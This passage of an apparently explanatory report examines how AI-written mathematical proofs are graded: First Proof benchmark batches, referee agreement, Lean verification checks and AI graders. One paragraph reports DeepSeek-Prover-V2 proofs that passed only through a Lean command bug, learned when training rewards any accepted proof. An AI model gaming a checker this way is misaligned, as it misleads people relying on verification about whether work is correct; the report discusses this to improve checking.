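- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the range up to 1/3 to two lemmas, which it attributed to papers that do not contain them. Even a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture.
- Momus proved the known case p = 1/k and then made the false conjecture that the inequality holds only for those values and for 0.

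All three referees of ProofCouncil's submission recommended minor revisions, and the editors agreed. The referees of the other three unanimously recommended rejection.

The referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and novel. Its main weakness was that it did not connect one of its own tools to the conjecture, although the tool was a special case of it in different notation. With that connection, it could have found the known partial result and obtained the contributors' bound as well.

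The human contributors' answer covers every value of p in a tiny interval near zero. ProofCouncil's answer covers a list of separate values, many of them much larger, such as 2/7, so neither answer implies the other. Both leave some values open, such as p = 3/10.

If only complete answers counted, problem 3 would not be on the list of solved problems, leaving six for all the systems together and five for ProofCouncil. But the contributors' own solution would also fail that standard. The verdict is easier to defend as a judgment that ProofCouncil made correct and new progress on an open-ended question. This progress and the flawless proof of problem 5 count equally in the headline total.

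Later work suggests that a full answer to problem 3 is still far off. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a new harness from a group that overlaps with UCLA's June team. In September, Ansatz worked on the problem for almost 29 hours over two sessions without internet access and found only a partial answer. The group counted this as a pass, which brought Ansatz's total for the second batch to ten out of ten, but it did its own grading, using AI models rather than blind referees to judge the solutions.

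### Changes in the third batch

Referees spent much of their time in June on proofs that turned out to be wrong. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A plausible but false proof takes up more of an expert's time than an admission of failure, but in June both received the same verdict.

The third batch, run in October, introduced negative scores. Each submission received an average correctness score between −1 and 1. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero. At the ends of the scale, a wrong proof loses one point and a right one gains one. To maximize its expected total, a system should therefore submit a proof only if it estimates that the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

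In October, referees also scored exposition and attribution separately, so a correct but badly written proof could receive a high score for correctness and a low one for exposition. In June, a verdict of minor revisions could mean a mathematical slip, missing citations or bad writing, and readers had to consult the reports to find out which.

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), much of the procedure stayed the same, but the maximum length of a human proof rose from 8 to 12 pages. The organizers ran the systems between October 2 and 5, again giving each one 24 hours. The referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9.

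### Results of the third batch

A problem counted as solved if the average correctness score was at least 0.5, a threshold that allowed for minor errors that an expert could readily correct. Jiang and colleagues report the following totals:

| System | Developer | Main base models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | 7 |
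| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems, but correct proofs were often hard to read. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four problems. But about a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition, according to First Proof's announcement of the results (2026). Solutions also did worse on attribution than on correctness.

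MerLean and ProofCouncil both used GPT-6 Astra. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did on its own, while ProofCouncil solved two more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of either harness, because both also called other models, but it shows that building a harness around a strong model does not guarantee a better result. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web during the test, while Siege and Humanize could not.

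Siege declined to answer problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 and received a zero for each. Three of its five submitted solutions were correct. Some caution was reasonable, since the other two failed, but Siege also skipped problems that other systems could solve. ProofCouncil missed only one of the ten problems, so it solved at least four of the five that Siege skipped.

That caution does not improve a system's headline count, because a blank answer and a false proof both count as unsolved, even though a false proof takes referees more work. MerLean ranks above Siege because it solved one more problem, but referees had to read six unsuccessful submissions from MerLean and only two from Siege. To judge how far to trust a system's proofs, a reader needs the share of submitted solutions that were correct, which was 60% for Siege and 40% for MerLean.

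### ProofCouncil's score in June

First Proof said in October that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. The editors also gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five passes in their verdicts, but they gave ProofCouncil six, the number that Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*.

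First Proof does not explain the extra problem. It is most likely problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to the technical failure.

Scientific American had reported a score of "six or seven" in June and gave a different reason, that some answers were near the threshold for minor revisions. The individual recommendations do not support this for ProofCouncil. Jiang and colleagues report that every referee of its six successful solutions recommended a pass, and no referee of its three unsuccessful ones did. Counting only the work that referees graded, ProofCouncil scored six in June and improved by three problems in October.

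Even that improvement does not measure progress precisely, because the problems were different, the human proofs could be longer, and the scoring rules had changed. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against combining the two batches into a single success rate. The large gain still suggests real improvement, especially since OpenAI's model also solved more problems without any harness.

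Jiang and colleagues report that Ansatz, running offline, also solved nine of the ten third-batch problems, but these solutions did not go through blind grading. Instead, a second language model compared the statements that Ansatz had proved with the published answers. The group describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of the proofs, so an invalid proof of the right statement could pass. For each of ProofCouncil's nine solutions, two or three specialists had read the argument itself.

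### The open-weight entrant

Humanize was the first system in a First Proof benchmark to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its base model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025 and one of the two that the organizers had tried on the February problems.

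First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four-month lag that Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks in May. Humanize's ten failures out of ten are strong evidence against that system, but weaker evidence about open-weight models as a group, because it was the only open-weight system tested. The test also did not include Kimi K3 without its harness, which matters because MerLean's result shows that a system can do worse than the model inside it.

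The organizers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027, so that they can study how these systems fail.

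## How far can the referees' verdicts be trusted?

Blinding keeps referees from favoring or punishing a particular company or team. It does not help them find a gap in a proof that every reader overlooks, nor does it remove other influences on the verdict.

### What blinding leaves in place

Every referee in June knew that a machine had written every solution. One called ProofCouncil's solution to problem 7 "the closest facsimile" to a real mathematician's work, while another found UCLA's "least like a mathematician". A referee who expects little from machines may read more suspiciously, or may be so impressed by a good proof that they forgive a gap. The organizers could not measure either effect because they had human proofs refereed separately instead of mixing them with the AI ones. The rule that correct mathematics earns at least minor revisions limited how far a dislike of machine prose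 could lower a verdict.

The texts also contained clues to their origin. Abouzaid and colleagues note that UCLA's solution to problem 1 resembled ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's, as expected, since both came from the same model. Momus's software inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some outputs, and referees remarked on the unnatural adverbs in its solutions to problems 7 and 9. Someone who used Gemini every day might have guessed which system wrote those texts. The editors' summaries don't indicate that anyone did, and each referee saw at most four texts, all on one problem.

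A referee may also have a personal stake in the subject. UCLA's solution to problem 2 followed Richard Schwartz's published proof, including its labels, but did not cite him. One referee wrote that, given the other papers cited, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The remark suggests that the referee was Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. He was well placed to check the mathematics, and the solution passed even though he had reason to be annoyed.

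The editors who issued the verdicts knew which system had written each solution, so the last step of the grading was not blind. They had little discretion when the referees agreed, but they had to settle the verdict when the referees split over ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8. They were choosing between major revisions and rejection, so their decision could not change the number of passes.

### How often the referees disagreed

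Abouzaid and colleagues published a summary of the referees' reports on each of the 39 submissions. For 24 submissions, the summary makes clear every recommendation the referees gave. The referees chose the same category for 22 of these and different categories for two (about 8%). In both of those cases, they still agreed on whether the submission passed. The other 15 summaries describe the referees' comments without listing each recommendation.

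One of the two splits concerned ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1. The problem is whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists, one in which each symmetry has a computable description based on some finite set of reference points, but no single set works for all the symmetries. Both referees accepted ProofCouncil's proof that such a structure exists. One recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other rated the proof essentially flawless, despite what looks like a more serious complaint, that a passage outlining the strategy was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The second referee did not count this against the proof because no step depended on that passage. The referees disagreed about how much a bad explanation should affect the grade, and the editors chose the lower one.

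The 8% figure probably understates how much the referees would have differed if they had worked alone instead of meeting in person. The referees of ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 debated its grade, and those of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 2 decided together not to lower its grade over a wrong citation. Also, 12 of the 22 unanimous recommendations were rejections, some of which were easy to decide. On problems 1 and 8, for example, Momus had tried to prove a false statement.

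Graders in other tests agreed less. *IMProofBench* (2025), a research-level proof benchmark from the project that later built ProofCouncil, had several people independently grade the same 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. In 144 pairwise comparisons, the scores were identical 56.2% of the time and within one point 89.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.40. These graders were less expert in each question than the benchmark's usual ones, which may partly explain the lower agreement. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, two human experts had a kappa of 0.57 on one set of answers and 0.52 on another.

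The October scoring averages the referees' scores, which can hide a disagreement. If one referee gives a proof 1 and another gives it 0, the average is 0.5 and the problem counts as solved. Readers have to open the individual reports to learn that one referee gave no credit.

### Why AI proofs are hard to check

The June submissions had the same imbalance that Tao describes in AI-written proofs. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the referees found abundant citations for routine steps and less detail in the most difficult parts. UCLA's solution to problem 9 even explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 8 was lucid and spent a long time on easy material, but its crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to insufficient standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

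A referee who spends time on each passage in proportion to its length will therefore spend most of it in the wrong places. Checking citations adds to the work. To reject a claim that a theorem appears in a certain book, the referee has to look for the theorem there, then consider whether it might be true even if the book doesn't contain it.

Correct proofs were also tiring to check. All three referees found UCLA's solution to problem 6 correct and complete, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 included figures, which specialists in both subjects rely on. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers took a mathematician hours to decipher.

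The referees had little time for this. On average, each of them reported on about three or four proofs in two days.

### How often experts accept flawed proofs

The direct way to measure referees' reliability is to plant errors in manuscripts and count how many they find. In such trials from scientific peer review, summarized in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. The same survey found few comparable measurements for published proofs. The trial figures may not apply to First Proof, whose referees were specialists told to put correctness first.

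Many journal referees do not read proofs very closely. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) lists four economic theory papers, published between 1985 and 2019, that passed refereeing even though each contained a flawed result. Its author has the impression that few referees in that field read the proofs at all.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded AI proofs, provides better evidence about careful readers. Its judges worked from written rules about acceptable omissions and could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) compares graders on that collection and gives humans a score of 90.4. If that means about one human verdict in ten was wrong or disputed, the judges did not mark most of those verdicts as uncertain.

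Errors also turn up after AI results are announced. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that three of the 722 manuscripts released in October were withdrawn within days over a sign error, and fourteen were revised. However, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined outside assessments of the company's ten August results, found that no confirmed substantive error remained. It did not rule out unresolved gaps, and it argued that the reviewers' judgments must also stay open to revision.

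Apart from ProofCouncil's unexplained seventh success, no First Proof verdict from June or October is known to have been reversed. This is only weak evidence that the verdicts were correct, because few people have a reason to reread a machine's proof of a lemma once a human proof is available.

Even a referee with a low error rate can accept many wrong proofs if most of the proofs submitted are wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a reviewer who applied this reasoning to a lengthy claimed proof of a famous problem in number theory. The reviewer declined to look for the mistake because such proofs almost always contain one and this one was very unlikely to be an exception, and advised writing the proof in Lean before submitting it anywhere.

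Suppose that referees accept 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the referees accept 90 of those and also 90 of the 900 flawed ones, so half of the accepted proofs are flawed. The result changes quickly with the share of correct proofs:

| Correct proofs among 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Flawed and accepted | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
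|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 1% |

In June, 17 of 39 submissions passed. If the same two rates applied, about 16 of the 39 had correct proofs, and about two of the 17 that passed had false proofs.

A second reader helps a great deal, provided the two make their mistakes independently. If both must accept, only 1% of flawed proofs get through, along with 81% of correct ones. In the first row of the table, that leaves 81 correct proofs and 9 flawed ones, so the flawed share falls from 50% to 10%. But two specialists who trust the same plausible citation will make the same mistake, and AI proofs contain many such citations.

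### What ten problems can show

Even with perfect refereeing, ten problems are a small sample. Statisticians express the resulting uncertainty as a range of success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96. For GPT-6 Astra's seven successes out of ten in October, this gives (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 40% to 89%. For ProofCouncil's nine, the range is about 60% to 98%.

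The two ranges overlap widely. Both systems worked on the same ten problems, so it is fairer to compare them only on the problems where their results differed. In the best case for ProofCouncil, it solved everything that GPT-6 Astra solved and two more. But if the systems were equally good and differed on two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same system solved both. The test therefore can't establish which is better. Larger differences are easier to detect. Humanize's zero out of ten gives a range of 0% to about 28%, entirely below GPT-6 Astra's.

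These intervals treat the ten problems as a random sample from a larger collection. The organizers chose the problems by hand, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about research mathematics in general.

Because the numbers are small, the organizers have run new batches, but a much larger batch would be hard to grade in the same way. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe a public contest on ten number theory problems that drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. One mathematician assessed the written proofs for the eight main questions, consulting the people who had set the questions. The reviewers also used AI-generated summaries and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to handle the volume. Sorani and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts are open to human error.

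### Objections to the choice of problems and referees

Because of the April trials, one could object that First Proof selects against problems earlier models could solve. The organizers reply that they wanted to exclude only questions whose answers were routine or nearly published. The screening removed only two candidates.

The screening may still have affected the systems unequally. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models used in the screening, while the other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not used. The final set therefore contained no problem that Momus's base model had already solved, but it could contain some that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved if it had been tested in April.

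Another part of the preparation favored the systems. Gilbert, whose own problem went into a separate public set, recalls that contributors rephrased their questions to get the best results from the models. She also expected the hardest step of her problem to be solved soon, because OpenAI had announced so many results in combinatorics since the trials. Screening against April's models may be a poor guide to what was hard by the end of May.

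*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead draws conjectures at random from recent papers, to capture mathematics "in the wild". This keeps the organizers' taste out of the selection, but referees have no human proof of an open conjecture to consult.

Because the test limits the length of proofs, a system that scores well may be able to prove a lemma with an eight-page human proof but not sustain an argument of a hundred pages. The organizers have raised the limit with each new batch. They also acknowledge that the test covers only proofs and say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions.

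The organizers let contributors suggest referees because contributors know who is qualified to judge a narrow subject, but those referees might share the contributors' tastes and prefer a solution like the human one. Graders can make mistakes when they compare a solution with a familiar proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge wrongly marked three proofs as incomplete because a longer human version treated an extra case, and experts overturned those verdicts. First Proof's referees seem to have avoided this mistake at least some of the time. They gave top marks to ProofCouncil's unfamiliar proof of problem 5, and one said that an expert in the right literature could have solved problem 1 in a few hours, though the contributors had needed several days.

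### Donations from the companies under test

First Proof asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test. By June it had received money from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a grant from Google.org was pending. Gilbert compares the AI companies' involvement to that of drug companies that sponsor researchers or even design the trials of their own products.

The organizers reply that the donations are unrestricted and go toward creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. None of the money goes to the editors or the foundation's directors. The organizers also sought funding from foundations to test noncommercial systems, and they publish full reports of their expenses. For the October batch, First Proof also lists the US defense research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund among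 its supporters.

Blinding makes it hard for a referee to favor a donor, and not every donor did well in October, when Anthropic's Siege solved only three problems. But the editors, who know who has donated, choose the problems, the rules and the systems. A foundation that hopes for another donation also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if nobody asks for anything in return.

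First Proof publishes the solutions and the referees' reports, so outsiders can check the verdicts, but the referees' names are confidential, which prevents outsiders from checking their ties to the AI companies. Contributors promised not to be employed by AI companies during the project, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention asking referees for the same promise.

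## Can a computer decide that a solution is correct?

Expert referees are scarce, and even careful ones miss errors, so evaluators leave as much of the checking as they can to software. Lean checks proofs written as code. Other programs test an explicit answer, such as a set of numbers that should satisfy an equation. AI graders read ordinary written proofs, as a referee would. All these methods leave part of the decision to people.

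### What Lean checks

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Authors can usually build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts review. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The kernel can establish that a statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but not that it is the statement the author had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official manual, makes this distinction and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that may be trying to mislead the user. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

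1. Compile the code. If Lean builds every file without errors, the kernel has accepted the proof, given whatever the author assumed.
2. List the axioms. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry" or declare any convenient claim to be an axiom. Lean can print every axiom on which a theorem depends, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard ones.
3. Replay the proof. A separate tool sends the stored proof through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem without a check.
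4. Compare the statements. A person writes the intended statement in a trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the proof in a sealed environment, checks it again and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

A proof with an extra axiom can still be useful, since an author may assume a published theorem that would take too long to write in Lean. But Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Results from the Ramanujan Challenge, the public number theory contest, support some suspicion. Human reviewers found 11% of the written proofs correct when the accompanying Lean code left statements unproved, and 49% when it did not.

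The kernel can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and similar programs. The usual defense is to run several checkers by different authors, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

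Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because of a bug in a Lean command. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A model can learn to produce such proofs without intending to cheat if its training rewards any proof that Lean accepts.

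### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a mathematician conjectures that two ways of counting patterns in a network always give the same number. An AI system writes this in Lean as "the first count minus the second equals 0", where both counts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The formal statement therefore means only that the first count is never larger than the second. A proof of this weaker claim could pass every check on the code even if the conjecture were false.

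Comparator would not help if the person who wrote the trusted file had made the same mistake, so someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found this kind of subtraction error among many others. Some statements left out a necessary condition. Others contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so a short proof with no real mathematics was enough. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, and for 398 of these they had machine-checked evidence of a defect. These figures are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and a warning can be a false alarm.

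A mistake that makes a statement impossible to prove does less damage than one that makes it easier to prove, because failed attempts at a proof would eventually reveal the first kind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version also allows zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false and can't be proved.

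A Lean file may also leave out the main result. Buzzard counts about 38 such files among the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code. One of the company's papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, so the announcement did not imply that Lean had checked every main theorem.

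The same problem came up in the Ramanujan Challenge. Sorani and colleagues examined four Lean submissions on one of the challenge's two open conjectures. One was a complete proof, another proved partial results, and the other two had major flaws and did not formalize the conjecture's statement.

A formal statement is harder to check when it needs more new definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

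He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since mistakenly leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem could still be provable while being weaker than the real one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who had presented the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), too many for any panel of referees to read.

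The statement, by contrast, takes up one line, and it was already in Mathlib. For a complex number s, it amounts to this:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians already knew that ζ is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the hypothesis excludes those values.

The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built this part of Mathlib, report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first version of the statement overlooked this problem. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so their formula gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. Had the value been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason, and an AI system could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Colleagues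 spotted the gap soon after Loeffler announced the statement, and experts had been examining that line for years by the time Alpöge released his proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the machine checks that Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file again on replay. The independent checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. In its comparison mode, con-leche also confirmed that the code proved the intended statements.

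A few runs failed because of limitations in the checkers. Five files exceeded a step limit in another checker, lean4lean, and passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support one construction in the proof. Someone who saw only that these versions had not accepted the proof might have wrongly concluded that they had found an error.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. The proof checkers had worked from an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

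In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running another full set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled and replayed every file, listed the axioms, and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. All the checks finished without errors on November 21.

Unlike the communities' certificate, Rubinstein's checks also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. The statements for this result were written for the release, so people had slightly more to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the 19 lines that state all the theorems. Two of the statements, for example, apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. They would be false if the inequality allowed 0, because some L-functions have zeros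 with real part 0.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, and his colleagues posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. A day later Rubinstein reported that it had passed all his checks, including a five-hour run of comparator with six kernels. The two releases state the theorems in the same words but use different versions of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found differences in some of the underlying definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

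Certifying the seventeen million lines of proof took about a day because nobody had to read them. If the statement had needed thousands of lines of new definitions, as Axiom's did, experts would have had to read those first, and adding processors would not have sped up the reading.

Certification did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, which he wrote with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims but proves none of them outright. The Lean code contains the full proof, but a mathematician who wants to use its ideas elsewhere must first work out what they are.

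A second claimed proof, released around the same time, did not use Lean. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it as a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Programs that check an explicit answer

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems checks answers without requiring anyone to read a proof. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program written to check answers to that problem alone. This works when an answer is hard to find but practical to test. Some verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others use specialized mathematical software. Epoch AI runs each system four times on every problem, and nobody needs to read the output until a verifier accepts an answer.

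The method excludes much of mathematics. A program can confirm that a particular object has certain properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. If a system proved that one of the problems had no solution, the verifier could not confirm the result, and Epoch AI would wait for mathematicians to accept the proof. The problems lean toward combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to this kind of question.

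A verifier may accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem. Some verifiers test for strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. For example, a program can test a method for factoring large whole numbers quickly by timing it on chosen numbers. Experts believe that no method could pass without a general breakthrough, but passing would not prove that the method always works. A verifier may also contain a programming error or accept an answer that meets the stated conditions in an uninteresting way. Epoch AI tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions and reviews the code, but it expects to adjust some of them.

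Epoch AI counts a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it, then retires the problem. It shows the number of solved problems on a chart but does not publish a percentage score for each system.

The person who confirms a solution can also assess how much of it is new. For some problems, any improvement on an existing record counts as a solution. Epoch AI says it will make clear if the AI system found a simple step that everyone had overlooked.

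Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and OpenAI had done so by the launch in July 2026. A company with a verifier can test as many candidate answers as it likes before announcing one. Repeated testing can't make a false equation true, but it does increase the chance that a wrong answer will pass because of a flaw in the verifier, which is another reason to have a person check the result.

### AI graders

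A language model can read any written proof, including the many that no one has translated into Lean. Its usefulness as a grader depends on how often its verdicts match an expert's.

Sorani and colleagues built a pipeline for the Ramanujan Challenge, whose problems ask for proofs of formulas for constants such as π and e. Participants sent written proofs, often with supporting code in Lean or another mathematical language. The pipeline has four steps:

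1. Scripts run the code. For Lean, they report whether it compiles and whether it contains gaps or extra axioms.
2. One AI agent summarizes the written proof and lists possible problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so a confident written argument can't influence the reading of the code.
3. An agent compares the two summaries and notes any conflicts.
4. A grader rates the written proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

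The team tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as graders, each with and without the pipeline. It capped spending so that the pipeline's extra computing would not give it an advantage. The test covered 137 submissions on the eight main problems, and 120 of the submissions included code. Human reviewers had judged 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed.

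| All three graders combined | Written proofs, no pipeline | Written proofs, pipeline | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the human | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Stricter than the human | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| More lenient than the human | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Wrongly rated correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline clearly helped with code. Without it, the graders agreed with the human no more often than if they had rated every piece of code "partial". For written proofs, the pipeline mostly made the graders stricter. They accepted fewer flawed proofs but also marked down 35.8% of the correct ones, up from 28.4%.

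The percentages in the last row of the table are shares of all verdicts, including those on correct proofs. The three graders gave 249 verdicts on written proofs that the human had not rated correct. They rated the proof correct in about 29 of these verdicts (12%) without the pipeline and about 20 (8%) with it. Most of those 20 verdicts were on partial proofs, and only about four were on proofs with serious flaws.

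As with human referees, those rates become a problem when most submissions are wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 proofs were correct, the graders would accept about 64 correct proofs and 72 flawed ones.

The comparison has weaknesses. Some disagreements may come from human mistakes, and because the reviewers used AI summaries, their verdicts were not fully independent of AI. None of the three graders was its maker's strongest model, so a stronger one might have done better.

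Other tests of AI graders have had similar results. In *GTBench*, agreement between an AI grader and two human experts on graduate-level graph theory proofs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (kappa), about the same as the agreement between the two experts. But the AI grader often disagreed with the experts about what was wrong with a proof, and it seemed to struggle with subtle errors in definitions.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that required three AI judges to agree before a proof was accepted. The rule disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, accepting 45 that the human had failed and rejecting 76 that the human had passed. The human had given 32 of those 45 proofs a 4 or 5. The judges could not give these scores, so they had to give a mostly correct proof either a passing score or a very low one. When a stronger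 model regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores, it agreed with the judges 45% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from borderline proofs. The grades resemble the seven-point scale of mathematics olympiads, and contest proofs are usually shorter and more self-contained than research proofs.

A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests for this with research papers that have known errors. The AI checker has to identify where the argument fails, and a second model compares the checker's answer with the known location. This is harder than giving a verdict, but closer to what an author needs from a referee.

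### Errors, cost and coverage

| | Lean | Problem-specific verifier | AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Any proof that someone has written in Lean | Explicit objects and algorithms | Any written proof |
| Main source of error | A wrong statement, a faulty definition or an extra axiom | A flawed program, or evidence that falls short of proof | The grader's own misreading |
| Main cost | Writing the proof as code | Writing a program for each problem | Running the model |
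| Work left to people | Reading the statement, definitions and axioms | Confirming the solution | Reviewing the verdicts |

Nobody has a reliable error rate for Lean or the verifiers to compare with the AI pipeline's 8% and 36%. Errors in Lean's kernel are rare, and running several checkers makes them rarer. A more common problem is that the code does not match the announced theorem, as happened in about 13% of the OpenAI results that came with Lean code. A knowledgeable reader can often find such a mismatch in minutes, while finding a gap in a written proof may take days.

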